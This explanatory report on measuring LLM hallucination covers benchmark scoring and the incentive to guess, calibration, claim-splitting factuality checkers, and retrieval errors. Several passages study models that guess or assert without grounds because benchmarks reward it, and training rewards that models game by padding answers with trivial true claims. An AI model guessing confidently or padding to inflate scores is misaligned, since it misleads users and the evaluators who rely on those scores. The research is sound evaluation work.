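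Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. A model can have a low rate whether it knows a lot or almost nothing. The second row below is an invented example of a small model that declines to answer nearly every question.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
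|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | about 57% |
| Small model (invented) | 3% | 8% | 89% | −5 | about 8% |
| Model that always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The small model has a hallucination rate of 8% because its 8 wrong answers are divided by 97 non-correct responses, while Fable's 12 are divided by only 21. Those 21 are also likely to be the hardest questions in the set. When the small model does give an answer, it is usually wrong, with 8 wrong answers for every 3 right ones. Fable's answers are right about 87% of the time, leaving partial answers aside. The hallucination rate is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

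### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring by accuracy helps to explain why models still guess. Their argument starts from the proof that pretraining produces errors even from flawless text, which works by comparing writing with judging. Suppose someone uses a model to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones, by calling a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain cutoff. The test set is half valid text and half random errors. The model's error rate when writing is then tied to its error rate when sorting:

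writing errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of erroneous ones. For a birthday, E is 364 and V is tiny, so V/E is negligible. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would have improved the model's predictions. A pretrained model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

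Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. According to Kalai and his co-authors, accuracy scores discourage this because developers use them to choose training data, methods and finished models. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, but "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful. A developer who reduces guessing can therefore expect the model to rank lower. Adding a few specialist hallucination tests would not change that while the main benchmarks keep their scoring.

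One remedy is to state the penalty in the question. For example, a model might be told that a wrong answer loses 3 points and that it should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The model can then use the penalty to decide whether to guess.

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. Four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. The results below are for questions that did not mention any scoring rule.

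| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at p = 1 without | Score at p = 1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it for all four if they deducted a point for each error. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard helped at every penalty tested, including zero. Declining to answer no longer made sense at zero, so the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers.

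This experiment shows what the scores reward, but the researchers did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper does not separate the two empirically. In a summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and say only that they encourage guessing. The SimpleQA Verified results also suggest that developers can influence how often their models decline to answer. Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions and GPT-4o 3%, although both companies faced much the same public benchmarks.

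Bad incentives may come from training on human ratings as well as from benchmarks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to this training because raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a similar argument that such training rewards fluent assertion whether or not the model has grounds for it. If so, better benchmark scoring would remove only part of the pressure to guess.

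Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object more fundamentally in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attributing false answers to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They argue that a transformer continues patterns in text and has no internal representation of what it knows. It has to produce some continuation, and a low probability means only that similar text was rare in training. Rewarding "I don't know" would then teach the model to produce that phrase in certain contexts, without giving it any basis for deciding when the phrase is warranted. They instead propose an external check that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks the answer if a claim fails. In their own experiments, this check prevented all false answers.

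A model that has to produce text can still decline to answer, since "I don't know" is text. The GPT-5-mini results suggest that models also have a usable basis for deciding when to decline. Under ordinary instructions, the model attempted 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions and got about 43% of those right. When told to guess, it attempted nearly all of them, and only about 9% of the additional answers were right. (The two runs were separate, so this comparison is rough.) Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that the model was still using statistical patterns rather than knowledge, but for evaluation it is enough that those patterns help predict which answers will be wrong. Their experiments show that an external database can catch errors, but they don't rule out reducing errors by changing incentives.

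*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a mathematical argument that hallucination is inevitable, based on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the true answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a small database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to every question it couldn't answer with them. The two claims are compatible because this program avoids wrong answers by rarely answering, so it is not the always-correct model that Xu's proof rules out.

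It is unclear how well the proposed remedy would work in ordinary use. Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to obey explicit penalties in tests but still guess when nobody mentions one. They also accept that three verdicts are too few to describe hedged answers such as "I would guess...", or to distinguish serious errors from trivial ones.

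### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. To check whether its confidence is justified, evaluators can ask it for a confidence percentage with each answer, group the answers by that percentage, and calculate the percentage of each group that is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. If only 50 of 100 such answers are right, the gap is 20 percentage points. Calibration error summarises these gaps across all the groups.

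In 2024, Wei and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to state their confidence in their answers. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but all four models were overconfident. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. No model had reached 30% accuracy on that test by then, so those calibration errors are of little use for judging current models.

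Evaluators can also test confidence without asking for a percentage, by stating a penalty for wrong answers and checking whether the model declines often enough. In the February 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the four models about penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. The negative scores also mean that fewer than 75% of their answers were right when the stated threshold was 75%, and fewer than 90% when it was 90%.

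A model can have low calibration error and still hallucinate often. Kalai and his co-authors give the example of a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence, which has zero calibration error. A model that is always right but gives every answer 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible calibration error. Good calibration can also be uninformative. A model that gets 40% of questions right and gives every answer 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to trust.

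*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* combines calibration with separate measures of whether a model declines to answer and whether it avoids inventing answers. Some of its questions are about made-up subjects, events after the model's training, or information left out of the prompt. It calculates calibration only from replies that give a substantive answer, since "I don't know" contains no answer to compare with the confidence figure.

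## How is a long answer split into claims and checked?

A page of prose has no single correct wording to compare with a reference answer, so checkers score it claim by claim.

Small error rates add up over a long answer. If an answer contains 20 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Claims in a real answer are rarely independent, because a model that confuses two people gets several facts wrong together. When errors cluster like this, more answers have no errors at all, so the true chance that the whole answer is right is probably between 67% and 98%.

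### One biography, step by step

Suppose someone asks a model about Elin Torsvik, an invented botanist, and it replies:

> Elin Torsvik (1902–1975) was a Norwegian botanist. She studied in Oslo and joined the university's museum in 1931. Because the museum had no money for fieldwork, she paid for her own expedition to Patagonia, where she collected 300 mosses. Her book about it is a delight to read. It won a national science prize in 1940.

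A checker processes this reply in six steps, usually with a language model doing the splitting, rewriting and judging.

1. It breaks each sentence into claims. The first sentence contains four: Torsvik's birth year, death year, nationality and occupation.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, which researchers call decontextualisation. "It won a national science prize in 1940" becomes "Elin Torsvik's book about her expedition to Patagonia won a national science prize in 1940".
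3. It drops anything that evidence can't settle, such as the opinion that the book is a delight to read.
4. It searches for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. It compares each claim with that evidence and gives a verdict.
6. It combines the verdicts into a score.

| Sentence | Claims after splitting | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born in 1902; died in 1975; Norwegian; a botanist | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | Studied in Oslo; joined the University of Oslo's museum in 1931 | 2 of 2 |
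| 3 | Paid for her own expedition to Patagonia; did so because the museum had no money for fieldwork; collected 300 mosses there | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Wrote a book about the expedition | 1 of 1 |
| 5 | The book won a national science prize in 1940 | 1 of 1 |

For the third sentence, the checker found a catalogue listing 200 mosses, not the 300 claimed, and nothing about the museum's finances. Both claims count as unsupported under the usual scores, although the evidence contradicts only the number of mosses.

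### Precision and F1@K

The simplest score is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. If S claims out of T are supported,

P = S / T

Torsvik's biography has 9 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, so its precision is 9/11, or 0.82.

Precision alone rewards saying very little. The reply "Torsvik was a botanist" would have a precision of 1. A second score, F1@K, therefore sets a target of K supported claims and measures how much of the target the answer reaches. It then takes the harmonic mean of this recall and precision:

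R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

With K = 18, the biography has a recall of 9/18, or 0.50, and an F1@K of 0.62. The one-line reply has an F1@K of only 0.11, and an answer with no supported claims scores zero.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of the same problem from a test of five methods for training models to be more factual. Training with one of them, FAITH, shortened the model's biographies to about a sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. That model had the highest precision of all those tested, including the untrained one, but the lowest F1@K.

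Recall in this formula is measured against K, a chosen target number of claims, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts. With a target of 9 claims instead of 18, the same Torsvik biography would score 0.90. K is often set to the median number of claims in the answers being compared, so adding another model can change every model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that such a change moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

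Answers with no checkable claims need a separate scoring rule. On a set of general instructions, FAITH's precision was 0.10 when such answers counted as zero and 0.78 when the researchers left them out.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three checkers established this procedure. Min and colleagues published FActScore in 2023 to test biographies. SAFE, from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), extended the approach to other subjects and used Google Search to find evidence. Song, Kim and Iyyer published VeriScore later in 2024.

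| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Breaks every sentence into "atomic" facts, each with one piece of information | Uses FActScore's instructions with additions | Extracts only claims that outside evidence could settle |
| Making claims stand alone | No separate step | A separate request to the model replaces vague references | Happens during extraction, with neighbouring sentences in view |
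| Dropping claims | No separate step | Drops claims irrelevant to the question | Leaves out uncheckable claims from the start |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Several Google searches per claim, each refining the last | Ten Google results per claim |
| Main score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

These choices affect the score. FActScore's instructions might turn the remark about Torsvik's delightful book into a twelfth claim. No evidence would support it, so precision would fall to 9/12, or 0.75. SAFE's relevance step might discard the claim about the museum's lack of money as a side issue, which would raise precision to 9/10, or 0.90. Song and colleagues objected to that step because it removed many checkable claims.

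The methods also differ widely in how finely they split text. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, applied several splitting methods to 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot). FActScore's instructions produced an average of 58 claims per answer, and VeriScore's produced 23. The claims can also vary between runs of the same method. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

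### Errors introduced by splitting

Splitting a text into claims can change its meaning. Hu and colleagues collected cases in which a judge reached the right verdict on the whole text but the wrong one after it was split, and classified the causes.

One type is the loss of a logical link. A text stated that French authorities had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 people because Imran Khan had criticised Emmanuel Macron. The split kept the claims about the visas and deportations but dropped the reason, so the checker would not test it. In the Torsvik biography, the same omission would remove the unsupported claim about the museum's money and raise precision from 0.82 to 0.90.

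Splitting an answer can also remove its main point. One text said that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw its approval of hydroxychloroquine for Covid. One of the claims split from it was "Other countries have proved something". A checker could easily confirm that claim without testing what the text said about the regulator.

Pronouns and other vague references cause a different problem, because the search uses only the isolated claim. A sentence clearly about Robert Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium became the claim "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which could refer to any bacterium.

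In the most surprising example, the splitter corrected a false text that credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. It produced claims that the two men had *not* founded these institutions. A checker would then confirm four true claims and pass the false text.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors made by two methods of splitting answers into claims, FActScore and VeriScore. Splits made with FActScore's instructions more often broke simple statements into redundant fragments, while those made with VeriScore's more often left out context. When the splitting model was asked to review its split for these errors and revise it, the accuracy of the final verdicts on a set of ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's instructions and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's.

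### Microsoft's test of claim extraction

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Microsoft researchers Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared four splitting methods on three properties, using the same 396 Copilot answers. The methods included Claimify, which the researchers developed, and DnD, which splits and rewrites a sentence in a single request. All four used GPT-4o in the main experiment.

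The first is entailment. If the original text is true, the extracted claims must also be true.

The second is coverage, which was measured detail by detail. The sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two checkable details, the numbers, and one uncheckable detail, "iconic". If a method extracts "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", the claim is factual but omits both numbers.

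The third is whether missing context affects the verdict. Suppose a sentence describes John Smith's support for government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". This claim has no pronoun and reads well alone, but a checker might reject it after finding that he opposes AI regulation. But "the court" in a claim about halting the 2000 Florida recount is vague without being harmful, because only one court fits. To test whether context mattered, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence on both that version and the original, and compared the verdicts.

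| Method | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable details kept | Uncheckable details left out | Verdict changed by adding context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |

The claims VeriScore extracted were almost always faithful to the text, but they left out 44% of the checkable details. The checker never judges those details, so errors in them don't lower the score. SAFE kept far more of the details but also sent the checker most of the material that evidence can't confirm or refute.

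Adding context changed about one in eight verdicts for each of the four methods, even though all of them are meant to produce claims that stand alone. Some of these changes may be due more to the search than to the claim, since a longer claim can bring up different pages.

Claimify also looks for sentences with more than one reasonable reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" leaves unclear whether each company did both. If the surrounding text doesn't resolve the ambiguity, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, which happened to 3.2% of sentences with GPT-4o. This avoids judging a claim the writer may not have made, but it leaves the sentence unchecked, including any clear parts.

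### An audit with almost no errors

A more recent audit found far fewer problems. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split answers into claims, and two of them examined 410 claims from 15 answers. They judged all but one of the claims (99.8%) faithful to the answer and 96.8% understandable on their own, and they found only three claims missing.

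The newer model probably explains part of the improvement. The texts may also have been easier, since the study's questions asked for biographies and for facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements, while the Copilot answers covered many kinds of question.

The auditors did not test whether splitting changed the final verdict. This matters because the claim about John Smith is faithful to its sentence and understandable on its own, but could still lead the checker to the wrong conclusion.

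Splitting errors may also cluster in answers with an unusual layout or subject, in which case the sample's 15 answers matter more than its 410 claims. A random sample of 15 answers would miss a problem affecting one answer in 20 about 46% of the time. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) makes a similar point about a program that extracts facts from medical consultations. A clinician approved all ten facts in a sample, which rules out an accuracy below about 70%, but a program with 90% accuracy would still pass such a test about a third of the time.

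### When splitting helps the verdict

Hu and colleagues tested how splitting affects verdicts. They gave a judge model search results and either a whole text or the claims produced by one of three splitting methods, then compared its verdicts with human labels. Their four datasets contained political statements, sentences from Wikipedia (WiCE), ChatGPT answers and the Bing Chat answers. The third splitting method also came from WiCE.

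The results below show balanced accuracy on two of the datasets. This is the average of the judge's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are smaller models that other researchers had trained to compare claims with documents.

| Texts | Judge | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
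| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On Wikipedia sentences, two of the three splitting methods helped the weaker judge, AlignScore, but all three hurt MiniCheck. On the longer ChatGPT answers, two of the methods helped MiniCheck slightly. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by more than seven percentage points with FActScore's instructions, which produced the most claims.

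Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A judge is more accurate on a short claim than on a long text, but every extra claim brings another chance of a bad split or a misleading search result. In simplified form:

accuracy without splitting = A(long) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(short) × (1 − E)

A is the judge's accuracy on texts of that length, e is the chance that a single search spoils the verdict, and E is the larger chance that splitting the answer and running many searches spoils it. Suppose e is 5% and E is 20%. If a weak judge is right on 60% of long texts and 80% of short claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 64%. If a strong judge is right on 80% of long texts and 85% of short claims, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 76% to 68%.

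The researchers did not measure e or E, but they tested the idea by changing the length of the texts. When they added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia sentence, splitting no longer hurt MiniCheck. This supports the idea only weakly, because the largest gain was one percentage point and every result was below 57%, close to guessing. When they shortened the ChatGPT answers, all three splitting methods reduced balanced accuracy, which supports the idea more clearly.

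In a further experiment, GPT-4o had to split texts of one to nine sentences into a specified number of claims. As that number grew, results on the longer texts improved at first and then declined. They were best when there were no more claims than sentences.

The result also depends on how the verdicts on individual claims are combined. Under a strict rule, a text fails if any claim fails, so the judge can reject an entirely correct text by misjudging one claim. Hu and colleagues instead gave each claim a score from 0 to 1 and passed the text if the harmonic mean was above 0.5. This is more forgiving, but enough true claims can outweigh a false one. If a text has two claims scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.20, the mean is 0.42 and the text fails. If a finer split produces ten claims scoring 0.95 and the same one scoring 0.20, the mean is 0.71 and the text passes.

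### ElementCheck and trained splitters

These experiments used models from 2024, but the finding that more splitting is not always better has influenced newer methods. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole and examines its parts only if its structure is complicated.

ElementCheck first discards sentences with nothing to check. In each remaining sentence, a language model finds the entities and records which pairs the sentence connects, forming a network. If the network is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, the judge gives a single verdict on the sentence. Otherwise, it judges each link separately, using the full sentence as context. If any link is refuted, so is the sentence. If none is refuted but some remain uncertain, the program rewrites the uncertain links as claims and searches again.

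The sentence about Torsvik's expedition could form a chain of four links, from the museum to Torsvik, the expedition, Patagonia and the mosses, so ElementCheck would examine each link separately. It would probably judge the whole sentence about her studies at once.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare ElementCheck with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both methods covered. When the only verdicts were "supported" and "not supported", the two had nearly equal balanced accuracies, 73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore. ElementCheck did better, at 57.1% against 51.8%, when the judge also had to distinguish refuted sentences from those without enough evidence. It needed about 26 language-model calls per answer, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE.

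Most of ElementCheck's gain in accuracy comes from the second search. Adding that search to a version that examined links in every sentence raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5%. Using the network to select sentences mainly saves work. It cut the share of sentences needing a second search from 59% to 21%, but raised balanced accuracy only slightly further, to 71.3%. In a separate comparison without the second search, selecting sentences by network was at most one percentage point more accurate than selecting them at random.

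In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to split text into claims. The training rewarded the model when its claims led a judge to the right verdict and when another model rated them clear, complete and checkable. The trained model produced about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 using FActScore's instructions. Its average F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 71.8%, compared with 69.8% using VeriScore's instructions and 65.5% using FActScore's.

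Training on the verdict alone was less successful. The model made fewer and broader claims, and it did worse on ChatGPT answers than before training. Magomere and colleagues also tested an earlier method that learns when to split. It produced fewer than two claims per text and caught only 8% of the unsupported Copilot answers. Splitting too little also lets errors through, because a search on a large block of text is less likely to find the page that contradicts one detail in it.

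### Padding and omissions

Many trivial claims can raise an answer's score when the score is based on counting claims. Suppose a splitter adds nine obvious truths to the Torsvik biography, such as "1902 is a year" and "Patagonia is a place". Precision rises to 18/20, or 0.90, recall reaches 1, and F1@18 rises from 0.62 to 0.95, even though the biography still contains the same two unsupported claims.

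Splitting an answer can produce overlapping or trivial claims. When Magomere and colleagues had people rate the output of four splitting methods, FActScore's instructions scored well for completeness but near zero for avoiding overlap between claims. One of the trivial claims was "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Core, a filter that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps only the most informative claims before the score is calculated.

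An answer can also be padded with claims that are true but do not address the question. Amatya and colleagues found such claims in about two fifths of the biographies from models that answered at length. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. These figures are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filtering model's removals.

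Training on such a score can encourage padding. One method that Amatya and colleagues tested includes S/(1 + T) in its reward, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 scores 0.67 on this term, while one with 40 out of 50 scores 0.78, although both have a precision of 0.80. The reward also includes a measure of relevance, but they found it contributed little. Answers with more irrelevant true claims received higher rewards.

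Counting claims also fails to detect misleading omissions. A biography of Richard Nixon could contain 18 true statements about his childhood, naval service and elections without mentioning that he resigned. Its precision would be 1, and so would its F1@K with K = 18. The formula penalises an answer for having too few facts, but doesn't account for which facts are missing. To detect the omission, an evaluator would need a list of facts that a good answer must include, which is a form of reference answer.

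### True claims that tell a false story

An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is true and nothing important is missing. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, who left Mike after he became violent and later went out with John. If a retelling puts the outing with John first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. A checker that judges each event separately would not detect this error.

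To measure this weakness, Zheng and colleagues built MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in order, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent story in the new order. The difficulty depended on the share of event pairs whose order was reversed, which was 5% to 15% at the hardest level and 80% to 90% at the easiest. For example, swapping two neighbouring events in a five-event story reverses one of its ten pairs, or 10%. People who checked a sample agreed that nearly all the rewritten stories kept the individual events but changed the meaning.

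The test measured how often a checker scored a correct summary higher than a false one from the same collection. Each checker had the original book or transcript, so poor search results could not explain a failure. FActScore ranked the correct summary higher 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the model FActScore was using, did so 64.2% of the time when it compared the whole summary with the source instead of splitting it into claims.

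Zheng and colleagues then built DoveScore, which separates claims about events from descriptions such as "Octopuses have three hearts" and checks the order of the events:

DoveScore = a × E × O + (1 − a) × D

Here *a* is the share of claims that describe events, *E* is the share of event claims that are right, and *D* is the same for descriptions. *O* is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a story consists only of true events but 30% of the pairs are reversed, its precision is 1 but its DoveScore is 0.70.

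With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore reached 65.3% on the benchmark, much better than FActScore but only about one percentage point better than having the same model judge the whole summary. On the most subtle reorderings, DoveScore did slightly worse than whole-summary judging, with 57.9% against 58.6%. The experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may detect more of the false stories when given the whole text. A better model would not help a checker that judges each event separately, because each event is true.

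## What does retrieval add, and when does the evidence mislead?

In the MontageLie experiment, every checker had the original book or transcript. A checker of general-knowledge answers usually has to search for a source, so its verdict depends on what the search finds.

A model may search the web while it writes an answer, and an evaluator may search afterwards to check it. The check is weak if both searches lead to the same pages. Suppose a model finds the fan page that misdates George Harrison's *Wonderwall Music* to 1969, and answers that he was 26 when it came out. The evaluator then searches for "Wonderwall Music 1969", finds the same page and returns "supported" based on the same misprint.

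Using a different model for the check does not remove this risk, because a second model that reads the same search results will tend to repeat the first model's mistakes. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as football transfers, company results and drug labels. They recorded where GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, went wrong with its own web search. They then gave Luna and five open-weight models the same fixed list of ten search results for each fact. For seven of nine types of failure, the prompts on which Luna had failed were more likely to cause failures again, with odds 1.8 to 6.5 times as high. This may be partly because some facts are hard for any model to find.

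A checker gains some independence if it uses another search engine, ignores the pages the answer cites, or words its query differently, as Saeed and Razniewski's checker did by searching only for the subject's name.

### What search gains

With search, models can answer nearly all the short questions used in closed-book tests. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, far above the best closed-book score. Annotators wrote those questions from web pages, so a model with search often only has to find the same page.

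FACTS Search, the part of the FACTS leaderboard that gives models a search tool, is harder because most of its 1,884 questions need several steps. Cheng and colleagues built it from four sets.

| Set | Questions | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that no single search would answer and that Gemini 1.5 failed even with search | How many solo albums had the most-followed person on Instagram in 2017 released before then? (Two) |
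| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | A program replaced the subject of a simple question with a description | "John Lennon's birthplace" becomes "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse" |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini wrote questions that combine several Wikipedia pages, and the researchers dropped those it could answer with search | What is the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years? (5821) |
| KG Hops | 356 | A program chained together links in Google's database of people, places and works | What is the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*? (*Grave of the Vampire*) |

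Three people then checked that each answer was correct, was the only possible one and was unlikely to change within five years. Finally, the researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. All models use the same search engine, Brave, so the scores reflect how well they search and read. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle keeps some of the questions private and tests the leading models itself.

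Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in December 2025, with 83.8%. About one in eight of the answers it attempted was wrong. It averaged 3.4 searches per question, while GPT-5 averaged 4.3 and scored 77.7%. By 25 March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 85.56%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Both top scores predate the models that now lead AA-Omniscience.

### Measuring the gain

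The difference between a model's scores on FACTS Parametric, which is closed-book, and FACTS Search doesn't measure what search adds, because the two tests use different questions, filtered in different ways. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% on Parametric and 67.9% on Search, an apparent gain of 52 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% and 63.9%, an apparent gain of less than one point. Gemini models also did much of the filtering for FACTS Search, which may lower the scores of other Gemini models that fail on the same questions.

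The gain from retrieval is the difference between two runs on the same questions, one with retrieval and one without. Cheng and colleagues report this comparison for Gemini models on the Wiki Two-Hop questions. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares two small models on French trivia. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on difficult questions about facts that change quickly.

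| Questions | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki Two-Hop | Gemini models of the time | 30% | 38% |
| French trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% |
| French trivia | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| Fast-changing facts | Gemma-4-31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |
| Fast-changing facts | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Fast-changing facts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |

The gain varies so much partly because a model has to write useful queries and understand the results. It also depends on the search tool. GPT-5.4 did much worse with third-party tools than with its own.

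The benefit of retrieval is harder to measure when models choose when to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) reports accuracies of 19% to 39% without search on multiple-choice questions outside the models' knowledge, mostly because the models often declined to answer. When GPT-5 mini and Grok searched, they were right on 84% to 86% of such questions. But this covers only the questions they chose to search, so the difference does not isolate the effect of searching.

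Search can also make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but reduced correct refusals on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The damage was greatest when a question left out necessary context, because the models kept searching even though the evidence could not settle the question. *WildSEEK* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude on factual and analytical queries, found no meaningful improvement in factuality from search. Search probably helps most with recent or obscure facts, so the average gain depends on how many of those a test contains.

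### The wrong person or place

A search for a name can return someone else who shares it. One question in BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, asks which animated film a 2023 article discusses. The question describes the article's author as a winner of the AIA Henry Adams Medal, an architecture prize. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *FINEVERIFY* that the medal had gone to someone else with the same name. The reference answer, *The Little Mermaid*, was still right, but anyone who used the medal to identify the author would have picked the wrong person.

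Places cause similar mistakes. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it matched footage that an Israeli news outlet had posted in October 2024, and named the street. Those details belonged to a different fire, though they made the answer look well researched. A checker can reduce these errors by accepting a page only if a second identifying detail, such as a birth year or an employer, also matches.

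### Answers from snippets

A search engine shows only a few lines of each page, which may leave out the sentence that answers the question. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search of PayPal's website, with Chriss's name in the query, and got 18 results. It opened none of them and answered yes, citing the site, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

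Luna answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time when it used its own search tool. When all the models worked from fixed search results, 6.4% of the answers from snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. A player's current club is usually in the first line of his Wikipedia article, and on sports questions the open-weight models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time from snippets, compared with 2.1% when they cited an opened page.

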